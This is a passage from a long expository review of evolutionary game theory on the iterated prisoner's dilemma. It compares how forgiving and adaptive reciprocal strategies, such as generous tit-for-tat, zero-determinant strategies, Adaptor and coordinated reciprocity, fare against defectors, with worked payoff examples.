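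A random draw seldom contains a strategy strict enough for this role. A set of 99 random strategies has only about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one with p above 0.95 and q below 0.05. Even the strategy (0.95, 0.05) would need a share of about 4.5 per cent to spread among pure defectors, well above the 1 per cent it would start with.

The infinitely long game also helped. When there are no errors and another round follows with probability δ, TFT must exceed a share of c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)] to spread among defectors (Sigmund 1998, *The Social Life of Automata*). With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.5 per cent for an expected length of a hundred rounds but 5.6 per cent for ten, so 1 per cent of TFT would be too little in short games.

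The experiment therefore shows that the sequence can happen if a strict reciprocator is available. It is weaker evidence about how long the generous population would last, because very forgiving strategies had died out in the first phase, when defectors exploited them, and could not return without mutation. Sigmund told Discover that evolution reaches such an end point only when the set of possible strategies is limited.

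### The proof for three strategies

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves asked whether the result depended on the particular numbers in the experiment. They could not solve the dynamics for a hundred strategies, so they kept the three that had mattered: ALLD, a near-TFT strategy (1 − ε₁, ε₂) and a generous strategy (1, q). The error rates ε₁ and ε₂ can differ. The proof covers any prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns exploiting each other is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation, including the donation game and the game with Axelrod's payoffs.

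Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove that a whole region of starting mixtures leads to a population of only generous players if the error rates are small enough and q lies between √(ε₁ + ε₂) and the ceiling on forgiveness. The lower limit, about 0.14 when both error rates are 1 per cent, ensures that the generous players are clearly more forgiving than the near-TFT players. The ceiling is the one Molander found, apart from a small correction for errors. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves don't calculate how small the error rates have to be.

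Other starting mixtures lead to a population of only defectors. With the payoffs in the table, the boundary between these mixtures and the rest runs from 0.8 per cent near-TFT players and no GTFT players to one-third GTFT players and no near-TFT players. A few strict players can thus have the same effect as many generous ones.

The paper illustrates this with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, and a q of 0.4. The population starts with 76 per cent defectors, 18 per cent near-TFT players and 6 per cent generous players. The near-TFT players first become almost the whole population, and then the generous players replace them. Without near-TFT players, the generous players would have needed to make up half the population to overcome the defectors.

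The outcome above the ceiling depends on whether defection gains more against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S). With Axelrod's payoffs, it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Then generous players with a q between about one third and one half can no longer displace near-TFT players completely, but the two types can eliminate the defectors and then coexist. If defection gains more against a defector, as in the paper's illustration, ALLD takes over from almost every starting mixture for a range of q above the ceiling. In the donation game, the two gains are equal, and numerical calculations suggest that all three strategies would cycle indefinitely, but Núñez Rodríguez and Neves have not proved this.

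The proof confirms that the sequence in the 1992 experiment wasn't a numerical accident. But it shares the experiment's main limitation, which is that it includes neither mutation nor unconditional cooperators.

### Generous zero-determinant strategies

A different line of work tests forgiving strategies against every possible mutant. It began in 2012, when William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The player needs to remember only both players' moves in the last round, and cooperates with a probability set for each of the four possible outcomes.

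Press and Dyson drew attention to extortion strategies, whose users either earn more than their opponents or hold both players to the payoff from mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the generous ones instead. In the donation game, a player using a generous zero-determinant strategy enforces the relationship

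(b − c) − opponent's payoff = χ × [(b − c) − own payoff]

where χ is a number between 0 and 1. Both players get b − c if they always cooperate. If the opponent's behaviour reduces the payoffs, the generous player loses more than the opponent. With χ at one half, for example, an opponent who ends up 0.5 below the payoff from mutual cooperation leaves the generous player 1 below it.

Ordinary GTFT belongs to this family as long as q is above zero and below the ceiling. Its χ is [b(1 − q) − c]/[b − c(1 − q)]. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.1, a defector earns 0.3 against a GTFT player, who earns −0.1. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 2, so the defector falls short by 1.7 and the GTFT player by 2.1, which makes χ about 0.81. As q rises from zero to the ceiling, χ falls from 1, where both players always get the same payoff, to 0, where the opponent always gets b − c. Stewart and Plotkin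 use the name GTFT only for the strategy at the ceiling, and they find that it isn't robust, although less forgiving versions can be.

Generous zero-determinant strategies also work when the game may end after any round. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) shows that their users must then cooperate in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation, so they are never the first to defect. If two players both use generous strategies that sustain cooperation, they always return to mutual cooperation after an error, as Akin proved in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), whereas two TFT players may not.

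### Robustness in a finite population

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection never helps a mutant replace it. In a population of N players, this means that no mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. They prove that, under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible mutant exactly when

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

In a large population, the right-hand side is close to one half. This follows from the general rule that, under weak selection, a mutant is favoured to take over if it earns more than the residents when mutants make up a third of the population. The most dangerous mutants cooperate fully with each other but not with the residents. When they make up a third of the population, two thirds of a mutant's games are with residents, and it earns less than b − c only in those games. A resident earns less than b − c only in the third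 of its games that are with mutants. The mutants therefore have no advantage if, in games between the two, a mutant falls short of b − c by at least half as much as a resident does, which is the condition that χ is at least one half.

The formula for GTFT's χ turns this into a limit on forgiveness. With b = 3 and c = 1, the largest robust q is about 0.11 in a population of three, 0.24 in a population of ten and 0.28 in a population of a hundred. However large the population, it never exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29), less than half the ceiling of two thirds. A population of generous players can therefore be too forgiving to be robust even when q is well below the level at which defection becomes advantageous. With only two players, no generous strategy is robust.

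The result doesn't depend on the mutants' memory. Remembering more rounds than the residents doesn't help a mutant exploit them. Longer memory might help mutants cooperate with each other, but the proof already covers the case where they earn b − c together, the most a pair can average.

Stewart and Plotkin also prove that in any population of more than two, selection favours some robust generous strategy over any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't sustain full cooperation. To test whether populations evolve this way, they simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, each starting with an extortion strategy. Mutations were rare and could produce only zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity.

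The more demanding test allowed all strategies that remember one round. The researchers ran the simulation until 10 million mutants had taken over and measured how long the population stayed close to each type of strategy. Except in very small populations, it spent more than a hundred times as long near robust generous zero-determinant strategies as it would have if payoffs had no effect, which is strong evidence that selection favours them. But these strategies make up a very small part of the space of possible strategies, so the population wasn't necessarily generous most of the time. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous strategies almost absent.

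In a third set of simulations, generous zero-determinant strategies competed with a few classic strategies in populations of 2 to 1,000. Defectors tended to win in the smallest populations. In larger ones, the generous strategies and WSLS did well, and which of them did better depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies present. The generous strategies did particularly well when mutations were fairly frequent. Stewart and Plotkin also constructed a strategy that selection favours over WSLS, so WSLS is not robust in their sense.

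The University of Pennsylvania's announcement of the research, *Penn Biologists Reveal That Generosity Is Linked to Evolutionary Success*, overstates the result when it calls generous strategies the only ones that resist defectors in the long term. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection doesn't favour an ALLD mutant in a WSLS population either, even though some other mutants can replace WSLS. Robustness rules out replacement by selection but not by neutral drift. When nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as generous players, so they can spread by drift.

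Stewart and Plotkin found in *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) that the robustness of generous strategies also depends on players being unable to change the payoffs. Their earlier proof treats b and c as fixed, but organisms may be able to change how much they invest in helping each other. When payoffs evolved along with strategies, with larger benefits coming at a larger cost, cooperation collapsed. The average payoff could fall even while the potential payoff from mutual cooperation rose. Depending on how costs rose with benefits, evolution could turn the game into something other than a prisoner's dilemma.

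### Groups of more than two

In a pair, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the opponent who defected, but in a group the same response also hurts everyone who cooperated. If all the reciprocators are strict, a single defector is enough to end cooperation for the whole group.

In *Generous cooperators can outperform non-generous cooperators when replacing a population of defectors*, Kurokawa, Wakano and Ihara (2010) analysed this problem in a finite population playing an n-player prisoner's dilemma. They defined generosity as the number of defectors in the group that a reciprocator tolerates before it stops cooperating. They found that reciprocators who tolerate some defection can be more likely to replace a population of defectors than those who tolerate none, and they calculated the best level of tolerance.

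Suppose, for example, that groups of five form at random and play a very long game. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 and produces 3, which all five members share equally. If everyone contributes, each earns 2 per round. If one member defects and the other four continue, the defector earns 2.4 and the others earn 1.4 each. The four contributors still do much better than if they all stopped and earned nothing. In the donation game, by contrast, someone who keeps cooperating with a defector loses c each round.

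The next table gives the difference between what reciprocators and defectors earn on average per round. Positive numbers mean that reciprocators spread.

| Defectors tolerated per group | Reciprocators are one third of the population | Reciprocators are 80% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.38 |

When reciprocators are a minority, strict ones gain little because they rarely find themselves in a group without defectors. Reciprocators who tolerate one or two defectors can benefit from each other's contributions in many more groups. Once reciprocators are common, strictness is better because tolerance mostly benefits the remaining defectors. To take over, a mutant has to do well enough both when it is rare and when it is common. In this example, if selection is weak and the population is large, a reciprocator who tolerates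 exactly one defector is the most likely to take over.

But once the defectors have gone, this tolerance lets new ones spread. In a population where everyone tolerates one defector, a new defector earns 2.4 while nearly everyone else earns 2. Strict reciprocators would stop cooperating in the defector's group, leaving the defector with nothing after the first round. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) likewise finds that a population of completely strict reciprocators can resist defectors if the interactions last long enough. The order that worked in pairs is therefore reversed in groups, where tolerance first helps reciprocators replace defectors and strictness then helps them keep new ones out.

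*Evolution of groupwise cooperation* (Kurokawa, Wakano and Ihara, 2018) checked whether the earlier finding depended on considering only group versions of TFT. With enough repetitions, adding other strategies made no difference, but changing the payoffs sometimes did. If the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute, the strategy most likely to replace defectors can be one that cooperates when few others do but defects in some situations when more do. The benefit of moderate tolerance is therefore less general than the example might suggest.

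### Games that affect one another

Forgiveness can also matter more when a player has several partners at once, even if each game involves only two people. Most models assume that one game has no effect on the others. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* (2018). In their model, a player may respond to one partner's defection by defecting against another partner.

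The second partner sees this as an unprovoked defection. A TFT player would retaliate and might also defect against someone else, so that one conflict spreads through the population. Reiter and colleagues found that TFT can't contain this spread and that maintaining cooperation requires more forgiveness than in isolated games. The effect is stronger in densely connected populations, where each player has more partners a conflict can spread to.

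## The case that adapting to the opponent helps cooperation

GTFT players keep forgiving even an opponent who always defects. A player who considers the whole record can avoid this by treating one defection after fifty rounds of cooperation as a probable mistake, and fifty defections in a row as deliberate. The case for adaptive rules is that their users can overlook mistakes, as GTFT players do, and still stop cooperating with defectors almost as quickly as TFT players do.

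Adapting here means changing one's behaviour towards a particular opponent during a game while following a fixed rule. In populations that learn by gradient, players gradually change the rule by adjusting their own p and q.

### Estimating how cooperative the opponent is

The simplest such rule is adaptive tit-for-tat, which Tzafestas (2000), in *Spatial Games with Adaptive Tit-For-Tats*, tested on players who interact with their neighbours. Each player keeps an estimate of the opponent's cooperativeness, from 0 for total defection to 1 for total cooperation. After every round the estimate moves a fixed fraction a, the adaptation rate, towards 1 or towards 0:

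after cooperation: new estimate = old estimate + a × (1 − old estimate)

after defection: new estimate = old estimate − a × old estimate

The player cooperates as long as the estimate is at least one half.

Suppose a is 0.2 and a long run of cooperation has brought the estimate to 1. If the opponent then starts to defect, the estimate falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so the player retaliates only after the fourth defection. One cooperative move raises it to 0.53, and the player cooperates again. After a very long run of defections the estimate is close to 0, and the opponent has to cooperate four times in a row before the player cooperates again. A single mistake only lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.8, so the player does not retaliate.

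How easily adaptive players spread among defectors depends on where their estimate starts. If it starts at 1, they cooperate with a defector for four rounds. With b = 3, c = 1 and an expected length of ten rounds, they then spread only if they make up more than 26 per cent of the population, compared with 5.6 per cent for TFT players. When the expected length is a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to 2 per cent for adaptive players and 0.5 per cent for TFT players, but GTFT players with q = 1/3 still need about a quarter of the population.

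Starting the estimate at one half cuts the loss to a single round, as with TFT. But a mistake in the first round then takes the victim's estimate below one half, and two adaptive players take turns defecting, just as two TFT players would. Their estimates settle into a cycle of about 0.56 after each cooperation and 0.44 after each defection, until one of them makes another mistake. A mistake in the second round provokes only one retaliation, because both estimates have risen slightly by then.

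A higher rate makes the player stricter. At 0.3, two defections are enough to provoke retaliation. At 0.5 or more, any estimate that starts below 1 falls under the threshold after one defection and recovers after one cooperation, so the player just copies the opponent's last move. The Axelrod library, an open-source Python collection of strategies, uses 0.5 as its default rate, so we can learn little about adaptation from tournaments that keep the default. The library also sets the starting estimate equal to the rate, so changing the rate to 0.2 would make the player defect in the second and third rounds even against an unconditional cooperator.

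In Tzafestas's spatial simulations, adaptive tit-for-tat was more stable than TFT and more widespread in disturbed environments, such as when success was partly random or the spatial layout was irregular. But cooperators who interact only with neighbours can protect themselves by forming clusters, whatever rule they use, so the result is weaker evidence about populations where anyone can meet anyone.

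### Punishing more severely each time

In *Adaptive Behaviour in the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu describe a rule called gradual as TFT with a longer memory. A player using it counts the opponent's defections and defects once after the first, twice after the second, and so on. After each series of defections, the player cooperates twice to calm the opponent.

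The calming moves prevent feuds. If one of two gradual players defects by mistake, the second retaliates in the next round, and the first then retaliates for that. By then the second player is in its calming phase and ignores the retaliation, so both are cooperating again three rounds after the mistake. However, neither player ever resets its count of the other's defections, so in a long game with occasional mistakes, the twentieth mistake would lead to twenty rounds of punishment by each side.

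How well gradual resists defectors depends on whether it also counts the opponent's defections during a punishment, which its short description doesn't specify. According to the Axelrod library, which contains both versions, only the one that ignores these defections reproduces the results of the paper that introduced gradual. Against ALLD, that version cooperates in 23 of the first 100 rounds and 85 of the first 1,000. The version that counts every defection cooperates in 11 and 17. Both versions cooperate in five of the first ten rounds, so neither gives much protection in a short game.

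Beaufils and colleagues also introduced a more elaborate rule, "bad bet". Its players cooperate until the opponent defects, then try four responses for four rounds each: TFT, unconditional cooperation, permanent retaliation after any defection, and repeating the sequence CCD. They continue with whichever response earned the most and reconsider every four rounds. They settled on TFT against ALLD and on unconditional cooperation against a suspicious TFT player, which ended the cycle of retaliation.

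Beaufils and colleagues tested bad bet in simulated evolution much like replicator dynamics without mutation. They ran it against 16 large families of strategies, each containing every rule of a certain type, such as all deterministic rules that use both players' last moves. Bad bet came first in 13 of the 16. In one contest with over a thousand strategies, it finished ahead of gradual, which finished ahead of TFT. They conclude that strategies do better the more they adapt. But they had found bad bet by generating combinations of responses at random and keeping one that did well in such contests, so its success there is partly due to how they chose it.

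Recognising exploitable opponents may also matter less as evolution proceeds. In O'Riordan's *A forgiving strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2000), gradual won a tournament of 38 strategies. It also led after the first generation of the evolutionary run, but by the twenty-first a strategy called "forgiving" had overtaken it. Forgiving works much like TFT, except that it stops cooperating with opponents that seem to follow a fixed cycle, and it cooperates twice after five rounds of mutual defection. When O'Riordan tested the two changes separately, the second accounted for most of forgiving's success, because the opponents with fixed cycles soon died out.

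None of these contests included mistakes, so they could not test the main advantage claimed for adaptive rules, which is the ability to distinguish mistakes from deliberate defection.

### Combining tit-for-tat with its opposite

An anti-tit-for-tat player does the opposite of the opponent's last move. This is a bad rule on its own, since it rewards defection and punishes cooperation, but *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) uses it to recover from mistakes. The player normally uses TFT and switches to anti-tit-for-tat after making a mistake. The player returns to TFT once both sides are cooperating again, or if the opponent defects twice in a row while the player is cooperating.

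| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who made the mistake | D | D | C | C | C |
| Other player | C | D | D | C | C |

The player who defects by mistake in round 1 defects again in round 2, because the other player cooperated in round 1. In round 3 this player accepts a defection without retaliating, and from round 4 both cooperate. Each has exploited the other once, so neither ends up ahead because of the mistake.

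The second defection also tests whether the opponent cooperates unconditionally. An unconditional cooperator doesn't respond to it, so the player using anti-tit-for-tat keeps defecting, usually until the next mistake. Yi and colleagues wanted this behaviour because it stops ALLC from spreading by neutral drift. They required that two players with the same strategy return to cooperation after a mistake, that the strategy exploit ALLC, and that no opponent be able to exploit it repeatedly. No deterministic strategy with one round of memory meets all three requirements. Four of the 65,536 with two rounds of memory do, and they differ only in what players do after both make a mistake at once. Only one of the four also returns to cooperation after these simultaneous mistakes.

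Yi and colleagues then added the new strategy to the 16 deterministic strategies with one round of memory, which include TFT, WSLS, ALLC and ALLD. They used replicator dynamics with a small mutation rate, b = 1, c = 0.5 and an error rate of 1 per cent. The new strategy took over virtually the whole population from 99.3 per cent of 4,854 starting mixtures. This is a strong result against these opponents, but they include neither GTFT nor any rival with two rounds of memory. The researchers called the test preliminary because they lacked the computing power to include the others.

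### Adaptor

The rules so far come from researchers' ideas about what a good player should do. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead designed a general framework, Adaptor, and used simulated evolution to set the details. An Adaptor player's internal state is a number that starts at 0. After each round, the player adds one of four fixed amounts to it, depending on whether the payoff was R, S, T or P. The player cooperates while the number is between −1 and 1 and defects when it is above 1 or below −1.

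Hauert and Stenull searched for the best four amounts with b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 1 per cent. They started with identical Adaptor players whose amounts were random numbers between −2 and 2. Each type's share of the population changed according to its payoff, and about once in 1,000 generations a new random Adaptor entered. In ten runs of 100 million generations, only players who added about 0 after mutual cooperation earned close to the maximum, so the researchers fixed this amount at 0 for ten further runs. They then put the survivors of all twenty runs into one population and let them compete until one remained, once for games with an expected length of 10 rounds and once for 1,000 rounds.

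The winning amounts, which the Axelrod library also uses, differ between short and long games:

| Last round | Amount added in short games | Amount added in long games |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperated, opponent defected (S) | −1.001505 | +1.888159 |
| Player defected, opponent cooperated (T) | +0.992107 | +1.858883 |
| Both defected (P) | −0.638734 | −0.995703 |

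The most important difference is the sign of the amount for S. In short games, being exploited lowers a player's state, and exploiting someone raises it by nearly the same amount. If a player defects by mistake, their own state rises to 0.99, still within the cooperative range, while the victim's falls to −1.0015, just outside it. The victim defects once, which brings both states back to about −0.01, and both cooperate again. Against ALLD, the player's state drops below −1 after one round and keeps falling, so the player stops cooperating almost permanently.

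In long games, both S and T push the state above 1. After a mistake, both players defect, which brings both states back to just under 0.9, and the pair recovers as two WSLS players would. But the states are higher than before the mistake, so the next one usually leads to two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. For the same reason, a long-game Adaptor soon settles into cooperating with ALLD every third round, rather than every second round as a WSLS player does.

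The next table gives average payoffs per round. Hauert and Stenull added 1 to every payoff, so each figure here is 1 lower than theirs to match the running example.

| Opponent | Short games: Adaptor earns | Short games: opponent earns | Long games: Adaptor earns | Long games: opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Adaptor | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| ALLC | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.91 | −0.82 |
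| ALLD | −0.08 | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.99 |
| WSLS | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.53 | −0.24 |

WSLS players earn 1.95 among themselves in short games and 1.94 in long ones, about as much as Adaptor players do, but they lose more to defectors. ALLD earns 1.57 against WSLS in short games, about five times what it earns against Adaptor.

Adaptor scores highly against WSLS in long games because it repeatedly exploits the WSLS player's cooperation. After its second mistake, an Adaptor player's state is high enough to require two rounds of defection. The WSLS player returns to cooperation after one, so the Adaptor player's second defection meets cooperation and raises the state again, for a net rise of about 0.86 every two rounds. The WSLS player therefore cooperates in every second round and earns hardly more than against ALLD.

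In the final test, Adaptor competed with strategies that respond to both players' last moves. Each strategy had four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of last moves, and each probability was 0.01, 1/3, 2/3 or 0.99. The set therefore included close versions of TFT, WSLS and GTFT with q = 1/3. Mutants entered at almost half the population at first, and at steadily smaller shares over 10 million generations. Early mutants sometimes displaced Adaptor temporarily. Once the entering share fell below about 44 per cent in short games, or 38 per cent in long ones, every invasion failed.

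This resistance is impressive, and the test included mistakes, unlike those of gradual and bad bet. But Hauert and Stenull had tuned each version of Adaptor to the test's game length and error rate. When players using the short-game version played each other for more than about 500 rounds, they earned less, because an unlucky series of mistakes could leave them stuck in mutual defection. The test also included no other adaptive rules. In short games, an ALLC mutant among Adaptor players earns 1.94 to their 1.97, so selection against unconditional cooperators is weak.

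### Newer rules that keep a tally

Li and colleagues proposed cumulative reciprocity in 2022. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that players using this strategy count both sides' defections and defect only if the opponent's total exceeds their own by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of three, a player cooperates with a steady defector for four rounds and then stops, so it loses about 4c in total however long the game lasts. Even with a threshold of zero, mistakes do not start feuds, because retaliation makes the totals equal and the player who defected by mistake has no reason to respond.

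However, these players don't exploit unconditional cooperators, so ALLC can spread among them by drift. Zhang and colleagues designed coordinated reciprocity partly to prevent this. Its players keep a count that starts at 0, rises by one when both sides make the same move, whether cooperating or defecting, and falls by one when their moves differ. A player defects until the count reaches a threshold k, then cooperates. If the moves differ while the count is at k, the count drops to 0 instead.

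With k = 1 this is the same as WSLS. A higher k means a longer punishment. If one of two cooperating players defects, that player saves c once, and both then lose b − c in each of the next k rounds. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

k ≥ c/(b − c)

which is the condition that Zhang and colleagues derive. With b = 3 and c = 1, a threshold of one is enough, but if b is only 1.2 times c, k must be at least 5. Against ALLD, the player cooperates once every k + 1 rounds. Against ALLC the moves never match at the start, so the player keeps defecting and exploits the cooperator until enough mistakes happen to raise the count.

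In a population with only the two tallying rules, cumulative reciprocity did slightly better than coordinated reciprocity. When Zhang and colleagues added unconditional cooperators (ALLC), these spread among the cumulative reciprocators. Coordinated reciprocators then exploited the unconditional cooperators and took over.

They also ran larger simulations in a finite population that began with defectors, with rare mutations and b at 1.2 times c. When mutants could use any deterministic strategy with one or two rounds of memory, cooperation stayed low. Adding coordinated reciprocity with k of 8 or more raised it sharply, even though the new strategy was less than 0.002 per cent of the two-round set. But this comparison favoured the new strategy, because no deterministic strategy with so short a memory can sustain cooperation in equilibrium at this low benefit, whereas GTFT, which is probabilistic,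 could do so with q up to one sixth. Coordinated reciprocity also competed with a broader set of over 200 strategies from the Axelrod library, some of them probabilistic or trained by machine learning, and outperformed them when b was at least 1.4.

The drawback of longer punishment is that it also follows mistakes. When 50 versions with thresholds from 1 to 50 competed, those with moderate thresholds were the most common. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) address this drawback in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* by adding tolerance. Their players cooperate only after a number of matching rounds. After a further run of matching rounds, they overlook one deviation, but the opponent must complete another such run before they overlook the next. This strategy did better than the classic strategies with one round of memory in most of the populations the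 researchers tried, and it kept cooperation high.

### Inferring the opponent's strategy

A more ambitious player could try to work out the opponent's whole strategy. In *Inferring to C or not to C*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) studied players who assume that the opponent is reactive and use Bayes' rule to infer p and q. A player starts with 121 equally likely combinations of p and q. After each of the opponent's moves, the player gives more weight to the combinations that made that move more probable, then uses the most likely combination as their own strategy in the next round. This is tit-for-tat at the level of strategies, because the player copies the opponent's tendencies instead of the last move. The player eventually behaves like ALLD against a defector and like GTFT against a GTFT player.

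Patra and colleagues also tested players who cooperate somewhat less or somewhat more than their inference suggests. They matched each kind with 2,601 reactive strategies, one at a time, in games of up to 700 rounds, and asked which side could invade the other. The less cooperative kind outperformed a larger set of reactive strategies. The more generous kind was more successful when b was high compared with c, so how generous an adaptive player should be still depended on the payoffs.

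Inference also takes time. In one example, the player's beliefs were much more accurate after 500 rounds than after 50, so the method suits long relationships with opponents who don't change strategy. When two inferring players meet, neither has a fixed strategy for the other to discover.

Evidence from a broader set of strategies also favours adaptability. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) analysed a tournament of 204 strategies from the Axelrod library and found that sophisticated players could recognise extortionate opponents and adjust to them. A statistical analysis of the same strategies under evolutionary dynamics linked adaptability to evolutionary stability. This doesn't show that adaptable players always cooperate, since they may also learn whom to exploit.

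### Exploiting others and being exploited

Exploiting ALLC can help keep defectors out, but the same behaviour can hurt players who do retaliate. Long-game Adaptor and WSLS players each cooperate almost all the time with their own kind, but in only about a third of rounds on average when they meet each other. An adaptive rule that cooperates well in a population of its own may therefore not do so in a mixed one. Bad bet players also used the CCD cycle to exploit an opponent who defected at the start but then cooperated whatever the Bad bet players did.

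Defectors can adapt too. Ibrahim (2022), in *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms of cooperation*, simulated cheats who cooperate just enough to survive. In the first of two models, agents harvest a renewable resource from scattered patches, and cheats take nearly all of it while cooperators leave half. When every agent had to bear the full burden of moving between patches, cooperators won almost all of 15 runs. But when nearby agents of the same type could share this burden, cheats drove the cooperators to extinction in all 48 runs. In the second model, cheats took less of the resource than they could have, and punishers were less likely to notice them. These cheats grew from a small minority to over 90 per cent of the population in most runs.

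Neither model contains a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a player who keeps a record of an opponent. Ibrahim chose the combinations of harvest and detection by hand, so the second model's results depend on the untested assumption that moderation hides cheats this well. The results are a reason to test adaptive rules against partial defectors, but they are only indirect evidence about how those rules would do.

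An opponent that repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once can exploit adaptive tit-for-tat. If the adaptation rate is 0.2, the adaptive player's estimate settles at 0.59 after each defection and is higher in between, so it never retaliates. With b = 3 and c = 1, the opponent averages 2.33 per round, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, while the adaptive player averages 1. Such opponents could invade a population of these adaptive players even though ALLD could not. A GTFT player with q = 1/3 would hold the same opponent to 1.67, because it retaliates against each defection with probability two-thirds.

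## The case that forgiving reciprocators let defection return

A population that resists every defector can still lose cooperation in two steps. First, players more lenient than the residents spread, which does no harm as long as everyone cooperates. Then defectors exploit them. Biologists call this an indirect invasion, because the defectors succeed only after another mutant has spread. The case against forgiveness is that generous reciprocators are especially prone to such invasions, because selection makes them more lenient until they can no longer punish defectors effectively.

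### How leniency creeps upward

Mutants who cooperate more than the residents earn more as long as the residents' degree of reciprocity r is above c/b, but once r falls below c/b, the advantage shifts to mutants who cooperate less.

LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, turn this into an exact rule for which mutants can invade. Let s be the fraction of rounds in which two residents cooperate with each other, and s′ the same fraction for two mutants. A rare mutant earns more than the residents exactly when

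(r − c/b)(s′ − s) > 0

When residents have r above c/b, any mutant more cooperative than they are can invade. The next table applies this rule to GTFT residents in the running example (b = 3, c = 1, an error rate of 1 per cent). It shows how much a rare mutant's payoff per round exceeds the residents'.

| Residents' q | Mutant with q higher by 0.1 | ALLC mutant | ALLD mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.95 |
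| 0.1 | +0.044 | +0.12 | −1.49 |
| 1/3 | +0.004 | +0.018 | −0.92 |
| 1/2 | +0.001 | +0.005 | −0.46 |
| 3/4 | −0.0004 | −0.001 | +0.26 |

Selection strongly favours leniency among TFT players, but this pressure weakens quickly as they become more forgiving. At q = 1/3, a slightly more lenient mutant earns 0.004 more than a resident, so under Nowak's copying rule with β = 10, the chance that a resident copies the mutant is very close to 50 per cent. Beyond this point, forgiveness changes mostly by drift, although weak selection still favours more of it.

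LaPorte and Nowak note that if mutants differ only minutely from the residents, selection never carries a population across the ceiling on forgiveness in either direction. At the ceiling, r equals c/b and every mutant earns the same as the residents. Drift can carry the population across, and so can a mutant that differs a lot. When a reactive population cooperates in 97 per cent of rounds, only about 1.5 per cent of all possible reactive strategies can invade it. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than half of those are above the ceiling. If one of them takes over, over 98 per cent of all reactive strategies earn more than the new residents, because any less cooperative strategy now has an advantage. Such cooperation therefore lasts a long time and then collapses quickly.

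### One full cycle

The following table traces a full cycle from defection back to defection. Each mutant in it eventually replaces the residents in the same row.

| Residents | Residents earn | Mutant | Mutant earns while rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.02 | TFT | 0.01 |
| TFT | 1.00 | GTFT with q = 1/3 | 1.88 |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | 1.94 | ALLC | 1.96 |
| ALLC | 1.98 | ALLD | 2.96 |

The hardest step is moving a population out of defection. A lone TFT player earns slightly less than the defectors around it and needs luck to gain a few other reciprocators. A GTFT player among the same defectors would earn −0.31. Once TFT players have taken over, GTFT soon replaces them, as in the 1992 experiment.

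The third step is slow, but defectors can return before it is complete. They begin to gain as soon as the average degree of reciprocity in the population falls below c/b. Among GTFT players with q = 1/3, that happens when ALLC players make up about 49 per cent of the population. In this example selection takes ALLC past that point, because ALLC players earn more than GTFT players until they reach about 73 per cent. The two types then earn the same, but any defector that appears can spread.

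How many unconditional cooperators a population can tolerate depends on how forgiving the reciprocators are. If mistakes are very rare, defectors start to gain when the share of ALLC exceeds

1 − (c/b)/(1 − q)

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 67 per cent among TFT players, 50 per cent among GTFT players with q = 1/3, and 33 per cent if q is one half. The more forgiving the reciprocators are, the fewer ALLC players it takes for defection to return. But ALLC also has a much smaller initial advantage among more forgiving players, 0.018 among GTFT players with q = 1/3 compared with 0.95 among TFT players. It is hard to judge from payoffs alone which effect matters more, so researchers have measured how much time simulated populations spend at each stage.

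### How long each stage lasts

The simplest version of the cycle has no generous players. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak studied finite populations in which players could use only ALLC, ALLD or TFT. The populations moved from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. Yet under some conditions they spent nearly all their time at TFT, and so mostly cooperated, even though ALLD is the only one of the three strategies that earns strictly more against itself than either of the others earns against it.

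The same researchers reached the opposite result when players made mistakes. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) calculated the long-run outcome of a Moran process with extremely rare mutations and a very large population. When only ALLD and TFT are available, the population plays TFT virtually all the time. Adding ALLC makes it play ALLD instead.

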